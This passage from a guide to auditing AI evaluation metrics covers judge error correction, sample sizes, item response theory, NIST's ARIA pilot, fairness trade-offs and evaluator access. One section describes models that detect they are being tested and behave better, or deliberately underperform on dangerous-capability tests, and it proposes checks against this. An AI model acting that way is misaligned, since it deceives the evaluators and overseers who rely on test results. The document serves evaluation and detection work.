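To save money, an auditor might measure the judge's errors once and reuse the figures for other systems. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased even if the mix of good and bad outputs changes, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is good. PPI++ lacks this advantage and generally needs fresh labels for each system.

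Judges are often less accurate on one system's outputs than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In these tests, using the same judge error rates for both models could make the more accurate model look worse and make that wrong ranking seem certain.

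The same thing could happen when the hospital updates its application. Suppose the update lowers the true failure rate from 6.7% to 5%, but the new summaries are longer and the judge now passes only 90% of the good ones. The measured failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%. Corrected with the old error rates, this becomes (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 11.3%, so the improvement looks like a serious decline. To avoid this, specialists need to label some outputs from each version.

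A judge may also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that caught only about 20% of known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, an auditor can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate without human labels.

### How errors compound over several stages

Many scores come from a chain of automated steps. To check a summary of a medical report, one model might split the summary into claims, another might find the relevant passage in the report for each claim, and a third might decide whether the passage supports the claim. If each step is right for 95% of claims and the errors are independent, all three steps are right for about 86% of claims (0.95³). For a summary with ten claims, the chance that every step is right for every claim is about 21% (0.95³⁰).

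Caban applies similar reasoning to tests of AI agents, where one stage produces the tasks, another simulates the user and a third judges the result. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban cites research that found flaws in the first two stages. In one study, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In another, agents' success rates on retail tasks differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

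The multiplication is useful as a warning but shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Caban calls it a heuristic and couldn't calculate the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined. Errors can also be related. If the same model simulates the user and judges the result, its biases may reinforce each other, so the real loss could be greater than the product. In other cases, errors partly cancel out.

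An auditor can avoid these assumptions by comparing the pipeline's final scores with specialists' scores for the same outputs. If the two sets of scores differ too often, the auditor can check each step separately to find which one to repair. Two judges can agree perfectly about a claim that the first step copied wrongly, so agreement at the last step alone is not enough to validate the pipeline.

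### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A score of 80% on 100 questions can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions they represent.

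If a model always gets the same 80 questions right on a 100-question benchmark, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again would add no information. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 88%, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. A hospital needs generalized accuracy because it cares about future patients. To estimate it, the hospital must test the model on old reports that resemble future ones, and no formula can guarantee that they do.

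Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depend on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \mu_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The term $u_i$ treats each question as a random draw from a larger population, and $\sigma$ describes how much difficulty varies.

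The publication reports tests of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave much the same accuracy estimates as ordinary averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore see one model clearly outperform another on a benchmark without good evidence that it would do better on other questions.

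The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and a test of logical fallacies. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent across runs, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help most with the table test, while repeating runs would be more useful for the fallacy test. Difficulty estimates can also reveal faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which an auditor should check and report.

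### How many cases to test

For a simple error rate, the auditor needs a rough guess $p$ at the rate and the largest acceptable margin of error $d$. The number of independent cases for a 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If critical errors occur in about 7% of summaries and the hospital wants to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points, it needs about 625 reports (3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.02²). Halving the margin would take four times as many.

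To allow for several reports from the same patient, the auditor multiplies $n$ by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of reports per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With three reports per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the hospital needs about 1,000 reports. Repeated runs on the same report are also correlated, so running the application five times on 200 reports doesn't provide 1,000 independent cases.

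If $n$ cases produce no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. To show that a fatal mistake occurs in fewer than 1% of summaries, the auditor therefore needs about 300 summaries without one.

Comparing two versions requires far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in critical errors from 7% to 5%, the hospital would need about 2,200 reports for each version if it used separate samples. Testing both versions on the same reports usually reduces the number needed.

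### Doubts about item response theory

The model of ability and difficulty that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks is the simplest form of item response theory (IRT). A common extension adds a discrimination parameter $a_i$, which shows how sharply question $i$ separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Evaluators use item response theory (IRT) to rank AI models, shorten benchmarks and find bad questions. But human exams have thousands of test-takers, while a benchmark may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch and note that models' abilities may fall into clusters. They simulated results based on six benchmarks to examine how far such conditions undermine the common estimation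 tools.

Other work from 2026 shows what can go wrong:

- With 15 models, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) couldn't get a two-parameter model to settle on an answer. The usual recommendation is at least 200 test-takers.
- With nine models, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that more complex versions of IRT predicted unseen results worse than the simplest one in three of four categories.
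- *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested about 100 models on translated benchmarks. Difficulty carried over between languages better than discrimination did.

A single ability score can also hide real differences. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that some questions systematically favour particular models. For agents, the score partly reflects the software around the model, such as its tools and error recovery.

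These problems affect the complex versions most. In the study with 15 models, the simplest version, which estimates difficulty but not discrimination, produced a stable answer and left the ranking unchanged. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) stabilises the two-parameter version by adding assumptions about which values are plausible. An auditor can reasonably use IRT to find questions worth rereading, but shouldn't delete questions because of discrimination estimates from a dozen models.

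### When developers optimise for the metric

A metric that passes every test can become less informative once people have a reason to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It can happen without cheating, because a developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select for whatever the metric rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

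For instance, a developer could raise the completeness of the colonoscopy summaries by having the application copy most of the report. The summaries would include every fact but be no more useful to a hurried doctor than the report itself. To detect this, the auditor needs a second measure that the developer doesn't optimise for. If mean $S$ rises from 0.90 to 0.96 over several updates while specialists still accept 88% of summaries, the updates have probably raised the score without making the summaries more useful. The auditor should then read some of the summaries whose scores improved most.

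Keeping the test data secret makes this and leaks less likely. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST programme announced in July 2026 tests models on data that developers can't see. Secret data can still lose its value if developers submit many versions and see the score each time, so it is wise to limit the number of attempts. If the test items must be public, the auditor can replace some of them every year and check whether systems do better on the old ones than on equally difficult new ones.

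### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and behave better than it would in use. It may also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In both cases the metric correctly describes behaviour in the test but is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

As a check, the hospital could mix 50 old reports with known answers into its normal queue, marking them in its own records so that no patient is affected, and compare the error rate on them with the error rate in the formal test. A large gap would need explaining. One possible explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of report.

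Item response theory (IRT) can also reveal unusual patterns of answers, even when a model's total score is ordinary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a strong model should usually pass easy questions, so it is odd for a model to fail them and pass much harder ones. The pattern could come from deliberate underperformance or from a simple error such as a faulty answer key. It wouldn't appear in a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

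### When the users change

The application may stay the same while the people using it change. Doctors who checked every summary in the first month may stop once they trust it, and a new department may write reports in a different style. A catch rate of 60% measured among experienced specialists may not hold for junior doctors.

Tests with simulated users are especially prone to error. Caban describes research that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate for them. An auditor should therefore repeat the validation for each important group of users, especially groups missing from the original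 tests.

### Operating data reused for another question

Once a system is in use, its logs provide plenty of free data, but metrics calculated from them can mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. California has required companies to report test mileage and disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. People have used these figures to rank companies, although the state didn't design them for that. A company testing on quiet roads can have fewer disengagements than one testing in a busy city, even if its cars are less safe.

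National crash reports have similar limits. Companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, several reports may describe the same crash, and the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven. An analysis of Waymo cars made that adjustment by comparing crash rates over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. This is better evidence, but it still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. Waymo was involved in the analysis because it had the mileage data, so independent replication would be valuable.

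Even good exposure data may be too scarce to measure the rate of the worst outcomes. If a type of crash happens once every 100 million miles, then by the $3/n$ rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement written before anyone interprets the data. It specifies the ability being measured, the outcome, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what is being compared. Writing one would help the hospital avoid a similar mistake. Suppose doctors corrected 40 summaries in January and 15 in June. The application may have improved, there may have been fewer colonoscopies, or doctors may have stopped checking. Nobody could tell which from the log alone, so specialists would have to review a random sample of summaries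 from both months.

### When to retest or retire a metric

Some changes should lead to new tests straight away, and the auditor can list them when the metric is first introduced:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider updates or withdraws the model used as a judge | Repeat scoring, damaged outputs and comparison with human labels |
| The developer updates the application | Human labels for a sample of the new outputs |
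| The hospital changes its report template or adds a department | The main accuracy tests on the new reports |
| Clinical guidelines change | Specialists' review of the critical facts and coded rules |
| The score rises but an independent measure doesn't | Close reading of the outputs that improved, then new damage tests |
| Test items may have leaked | The same measurement on unseen items |

Gradual changes may not trigger any of these, so a small check at fixed intervals is also worthwhile. Specialists might label 50 random summaries every three months. That is too few to detect a small decline, but if 7% of summaries normally have a critical error, finding ten with one in the sample would be a clear warning.

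An auditor should retire a metric if it no longer affects any decision, for example because every product passes easily and harder cases aren't available. The auditor should also retire it if the test items have leaked and nobody can replace them, or if the score no longer predicts the outcomes it was meant to. When a replacement metric is ready, the auditor should run both metrics on the same outputs at least once. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a change in the published figures came from the system or the new metric.

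## Combining measures into a finding and reporting the gaps

An audit may produce conflicting results, and the hospital still has to decide whether to launch the system. The auditor can report a profile, which lists the results separately, or a weighted total, which adds them into one number. The auditor can also set gates, which reject any system that falls below a threshold on a chosen measure. These methods can produce opposite findings from the same results.

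### How weights and gates decide a ranking

Suppose a hospital tests two summarising applications on ordinary reports and on difficult ones, and scores each by the share of reports it handles correctly:

| Method | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile (ordinary, difficult) | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.80 | A on ordinary reports, B on difficult ones |
| Total with equal weights | 0.775 | 0.80 | B |
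| Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.845 | 0.80 | A |
| Gate of 0.70 on difficult reports | Fails | Passes | B |
| Gate of 0.90 on ordinary reports | Passes | Fails | A |

If $w$ is the weight on ordinary reports, the totals are equal when

$$0.95w + 0.60(1-w) = 0.80$$

which gives a $w$ of about 0.57. Few people could say whether the right weight is 0.55 or 0.60, but the hospital can work it out from facts it knows. If 80% of its reports are ordinary and all errors are equally harmful, $w$ should be 0.8 and A is better. B is better only if an error on a difficult report does more than three times as much harm as one on an ordinary report, and clinicians can probably judge whether it does.

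Changing the scale of a measure also changes how much it counts toward the total. Suppose the hospital keeps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but rescales the scores on difficult reports, so that the worst product on the market (0.50) gets 0 and the best (0.90) gets 1. A's 0.60 becomes 0.25 and B's 0.80 becomes 0.75. The totals are now 0.74 for A and 0.785 for B, so B wins.

A profile avoids these problems, but it leaves the decision to the reader, who may pick whichever number suits them. Gates are appropriate for failures that nothing else can make up for, as they are inside a single metric. But each added gate makes it more likely that a good application will fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent gates, it has only a 74% chance of passing them all.

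For most audits, it makes sense to use a few gates and report everything else as a profile. A weighted total is useful when someone has to rank many products. The auditor should then publish the weights, the scales and the point at which the ranking would change.

### Who sets a threshold and on what evidence

Unless a law sets the threshold, the managers accountable for the application should set it, with advice from clinicians and patients. An auditor can challenge a threshold that seems too lenient, but an auditor who sets one will end up judging their own choice.

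Evidence can include how well people or simpler systems do the same job. NIST recommends such comparisons in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the actions the framework suggests under Measure, one of its four functions. These actions include defining acceptable limits, saying what to do if the system exceeds them, and recording each decision to go ahead or stop.

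The hospital can also derive the error limit from the harm it will tolerate. In the invented study with planted errors, doctors missed 40% of critical errors. If the hospital accepts uncorrected critical errors in at most 1% of summaries, the application can make critical errors in at most 2.5% of them (1% / 0.40). The 5% limit used so far would allow uncorrected errors in 2% of summaries, so either the limit or the tolerance has to change.

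Thresholds also need a rule for uncertainty. The application's critical error rate of 7% has a confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. This includes the 5% limit, so the test doesn't establish whether the application meets it. If the hospital wants to stop checking summaries, it is reasonable to require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, which in a test of 200 summaries means no more than three critical errors. The auditor should agree this rule before the test, because someone who has already seen the result may be tempted to call 7% "probably fine" or to ignore the interval around 3%.

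### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is a detailed attempt to combine different kinds of evidence. As Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application performed at least one of three tasks, which stood in for more serious risks:

| Task | What the application had to do | Risk it stood in for |
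|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help plan a trip | Confident false statements |

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for a way to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a person with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, for example by getting it to invent a landmark. In field testing, people used the application for their own ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook.

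An application could break a guardrail by giving prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so the pilot covered over-refusal as well.

The pilot then collected questionnaires from red teamers and field testers, and annotations from seven experts. Field testers, for instance, rated the information on a seven-point scale from "unhelpful" to "helpful" and said whether it had revealed spoilers. The experts read the conversations and judged, for example, whether the application had broken a guardrail and whether its information was up to date. They made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations (NIST, 2025).

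When asked whether a guardrail had failed, the experts answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times. A smaller set of calibrated answers had 49 yes and 218 no. Yes therefore made up 29% of definite answers in the uncalibrated set and 18% in the calibrated one. Because the sets differ in size, the gap doesn't show how much calibration changed the experts' minds, but it is a good reason to publish both sets.

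### How a measurement tree works

The pilot's results go into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurement tree as a structure with data at the bottom, in which each higher point summarises the points directly below it. The designer chooses how to group the points and how to summarise each group.

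The grouping and the aggregation function both affect the result. For example, if a designer groups four data points with the values 1, 3, 2 and 2 as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and uses the average throughout, each group scores 2 and the whole tree scores 2. Using the maximum instead gives 3. If the designer keeps the average but groups the values as (1) and (3, 2, 2), the groups score 1 and 2.33, and the tree scores 1.67. Grouping therefore also sets weights, because the single 1 now counts as much as the other three values together.

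The pilot version of CoRIx measured only the risk that an application isn't valid and reliable. It works as follows:

1. Every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
2. For each question, the index averages the answers from all sessions.
3. It averages the questions, separately for experts and testers.
4. For each kind of testing, it averages the experts' score and the testers' score. Model testing has only an experts' score.
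5. The overall score is the highest of the three testing scores.

For field testers' answers, steps 2 and 3 use the median instead of the average.

Taking the maximum in the last step is cautious because a good result in one kind of testing can't offset a bad one in another. The averages in the earlier steps don't prevent this kind of offsetting.

### What the ARIA pilot found

NIST published trees for three combinations of application and task, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions:

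| Risk score out of 10 | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application C's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, because the index takes the maximum of the three kinds of testing. Averaging them would have given 4.16. Field testers were fairly happy with the application, and their answers alone gave a risk of 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap: the users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first would be alarming, while the last would make the score weak evidence about the application. The model testing sample was also small.

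Application B shows why it helps to keep expert and user ratings separate. Its field testers gave it the worst marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, with a risk of 5.00 on each, but a risk of 0 for revealing spoilers. Experts who read field-test conversations gave it a risk of 3.26 for broken guardrails. One possible reason for the difference is that the application withheld harmless information. Experts counted that as a violation, but the only guardrail failure users rated was revealing spoilers.

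Averaging scores up the tree can also hide a problem. In model testing, application A scored 3.00 for broken guardrails, but its scores on the other four questions were 0, 0, 0 and 0.62, so the average was 0.72. A reader who looked only at the upper levels would miss the guardrail result. Publishing the whole tree, as NIST did, lets readers find it.

### Limits of the index

NIST warns that comparisons between the three columns aren't meaningful, because each has a different application and task. The scores also come without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether a half-point difference is due to chance. This matters especially for the overall score, because when several scores are uncertain, the highest tends to be one inflated by chance.

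The pilot also weighted its questions equally, regardless of how much evidence there was for each. Experts made 964 annotations on risk but only 65 on content quality, yet a question from either category had the same weight in the experts' average. One content question, on superfluous information, produced risk scores of 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications in field testing. Nearly identical scores don't help describe such different applications, and may reflect how NIST converted the answers to the 10-point scale.

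NIST chose which questions counted towards validity only after testing. It plans to choose them earlier in future, and is exploring weights and ways to carry uncertainty up the tree. An auditor who borrows the method should fix the tree before testing, as with any other metric.

ARIA isn't a certification scheme. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division involved, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex. Future versions will let agencies or industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. This makes sense for internal decisions, but organisations with different tolerances would no longer have comparable scores.

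In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. A month earlier it had released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organisation chooses a set of tests to match its own objectives, with no standard list that every system must pass. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, welcomes this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* but expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist. Marks would ask what an evaluation proved and what it left out before asking whether the system passed.

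### The AI Solutions Quality Index

The AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), from the assurance company Resaro, keeps its measures separate. It rates a system on about two dozen indicators chosen for the use case, each with five levels instead of a pass or fail. According to Resaro's *AI Assurance Forum Report*, every indicator links to automated technical tests, so an organisation can repeat them after an update.

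The index is meant to help buyers who otherwise rely on vendors' benchmark scores and demonstrations. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports a comparison with cars, whose buyers can look up crash-test ratings and fuel consumption. The OECD catalogue entry *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* adds that people struggle to agree on what is "good enough" if they can't describe levels of quality.

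Levels are easier for managers to read than a tree of decimal scores, and a buyer can set requirements with them, such as level 4 for accuracy and level 3 for speed. But they discard information. Suppose level 4 starts at 90% accuracy and level 5 at 95%. Applications with 89.9% and 90.1% get different levels, although a test on 200 reports is too small to distinguish them. An application with 94.9% gets the same level as the one with 90.1%, despite making about half as many errors. The auditor should therefore publish the underlying result and its confidence interval beside each level. Levels are ordinal, so averaging them has the same problem as averaging other ordinal ratings.

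The index's indicators are also meant not to overlap. This is difficult to achieve, as shown by the benchmarks that turned out to track general ability. In case studies from public administration, public safety and legal services, the index led to clearer deployment decisions and identified specific faults to fix first. Resaro ran these case studies itself, so they are better evidence that the method is workable than that it outperforms the alternatives.

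ARIA's tree is more useful for learning why experts and users disagree, while the quality index is better for repeatedly checking a product whose purpose is settled. A hospital could use levels to monitor the colonoscopy application each month and keep the critical error rate as a separate pass/fail requirement.

### Fairness metrics that can't all be equal

Choosing how to combine measures is harder when no system can satisfy all of them. Suppose a tool flags patients who need an early repeat colonoscopy. Half of the older patients need one, but only a fifth of the younger patients do. The tool has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7 in both groups:

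| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 600 |
| Need an early repeat | 300 (50%) | 120 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 84 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 56 |
| Precision | 210/350 = 0.6 | 84/140 = 0.6 |
| Recall | 210/300 = 0.7 | 84/120 = 0.7 |
| False-positive rate | 140/300 = 46.7% | 56/480 = 11.7% |

An older patient who doesn't need an early repeat is four times as likely as a younger one to get a flag anyway. This follows from arithmetic and isn't a fault that the developer could remove. If $b$ is the base rate (the share who need an early repeat), $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, then

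$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times R$$

If a tool has the same precision and recall for every group, its false-positive rate for each group depends only on that group's base rate. Groups with different base rates must then have different false-positive rates, unless the tool raises no false alarms or catches nobody.

The developer could make the false-positive rates equal by giving up equal precision. If the tool still caught 210 older patients but wrongly flagged only 35, the false-positive rate would be 11.7% in both groups. The tool's precision would then be 0.86 for older patients and 0.6 for younger ones, so a doctor would have to read the same flag differently depending on the patient's age.

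The Measure function suggests, but does not require, several general fairness metrics. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the tool flags, much as the impact ratio does. Equal opportunity compares recall, and equalized odds compares both recall and the false-positive rate. The tool in the table meets equal opportunity but fails the other two, so a developer and a critic could truthfully report opposite findings about its fairness by citing different metrics.

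The auditor therefore has to say which measure takes priority and why. The choice depends mainly on which error does more harm, and to whom. For this tool, recall should probably take priority, because a missed patient may develop cancer, while a wrongly flagged one has an unneeded but usually safe examination. If the tool picked people for fraud investigations, there would be a stronger case for the false-positive rate, because false positives would harm innocent people. In both cases the auditor should make the choice before seeing the results, consult people from the affected groups, and publish the other measures alongside the chosen one.

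### What the report must state

Readers of an audit report need enough information to disagree with it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a science benchmark whose results people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. By the same standard, the auditor of the colonoscopy application could claim that the application made few critical errors on one hospital's reports, but not that it is safe.

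The NIST framework actions that Winters and Fergusson list also include recording the metrics that the organisation considered but didn't use, and any risks it won't measure, with a justification. The organisation should also record its assumptions about whether a proxy reflects the concept being measured, and how the test setting differs from real use. The framework is voluntary, so these actions are mandatory only if a contract, a law or the organisation's own policy adopts it. An auditor can ask the hospital to agree to use them as audit criteria.

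For the critical error rate, the report could contain an entry like this one, in which the results are invented:

| The report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of summaries that get the number of polyps, the largest size or the tissue type wrong; lower is better |
| Instrument | 200 reports from one hospital, one per patient; fixed rules compare the facts with specialists' readings |
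| Result and uncertainty | 14 of 200, or 7%; 95% confidence interval 4% to 11% |
| Threshold | At most 5%, set by the hospital's managers before the test |
| Finding | The test doesn't show that the application meets the limit |
| Known failures of the metric | It ignores invented statements about other matters; specialists' readings may contain mistakes |
| Metrics considered but not used | Word overlap, because a wrong polyp count barely lowers it |
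| Requirements left unmeasured | Effect on cancer rates, because it would take years to observe |

The overall finding should follow from such entries and be no broader than they are. Here the auditor could write that the evidence doesn't support ending manual checks, that a larger test might settle the matter, and that nobody has measured what happens to patients. A manager may find this less satisfying than a grade, but can see from it what to do next.

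The auditor should also explain why something was "not measured," because the right response depends on the reason. If the auditor lacked time, the hospital can pay for more work. If no valid metric exists, someone has to develop one. If the company refused to provide the data, readers may reasonably trust its other claims less.

### Evaluation cards

Researchers have proposed standard forms, called evaluation cards, to make such details easier to find. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a system that collects published results automatically and shows what is missing (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). They derived its fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists while refining it. For each result, the card shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be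 compared with other scores.

The cards also trace each score to its source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a particular 500-question version. A reader who knew only the benchmark's name could easily compare that score with one from a different set of questions.

Applied to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, the system found large gaps:

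- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as how random the model's output was.
- The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

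On 180 pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers filled in none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators filled in 16.6% on average. Some of the missing details may exist in places that the system didn't search. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, so some of the disagreements may be random. But even if the true gaps are considerably smaller, most published scores come with too little information for an auditor to reproduce them.

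Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard. This avoids rewarding people for filling in boxes badly, but a developer faces no direct penalty for leaving them empty. An auditor can be stricter and refuse to rely on a score if the settings are missing.

A card can also describe the metric instead of the result. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) presents one for explainable AI (XAI) metrics, which measure the quality of explanations of a model's predictions. The card has fields for the metric's assumptions, the evidence that it is valid and its known failures. Two less common fields cover how someone could get a good score without improving the property being measured, and which metric takes priority if two conflict.

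Gipiškis and Kurasova's worked example is a metric that hides the parts of an image marked as important in an explanation, then checks whether the model becomes less confident. An explanation could score well by marking parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural, even if the model hadn't relied on them. For the colonoscopy application, the same field would record that copying most of the report into the summary could lower the critical error rate. The card is only a template, and they haven't tested whether it improves audits. But these two fields take a few minutes to fill in and would reveal problems that a list of scores misses.

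### Why access alone isn't evidence

Outside evaluators have long complained that AI companies show them too little. In September 2026 several leading companies called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is developing the model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't see by querying the model.

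These are good arguments that some claims can't be checked without access, but access only gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction and asks how to ensure that evaluation results are useful.

Suppose an evaluator inside a company reads 300 records of a model's internal use and finds no dangerous behaviour. If the evaluator drew the records at random and would have recognised the behaviour, its rate is probably below 1%, by the $3/n$ rule. If the company chose the records, the evaluator can't put any limit on the rate, whatever their level of access. The evaluator also needs a definition of dangerous behaviour and a test of whether they would notice it, such as planted examples.

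The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and access. AI companies shouldn't own them, have other significant business with them or pay them based on what they find.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard is too weak. The standard covers current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It also can't remove the incentive to please a company that decides whom to invite back. Disclosure alone can't easily address that incentive, because an evaluator may soften a finding without any payment or explicit threat. Longer contracts that a company can't end over an unwelcome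 result would help, as would letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

The access companies provide can also differ from what was promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

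An audit report should therefore describe the auditor's access as part of the measurement method. It should state which systems and records the auditor asked for, what the company refused, who chose the samples, and whether the company could review or change the audit report's text. For example, if the hospital's IT department had picked the 200 colonoscopy reports, the auditor should say so beside the 7%, because the department might have left out reports that the application couldn't read.
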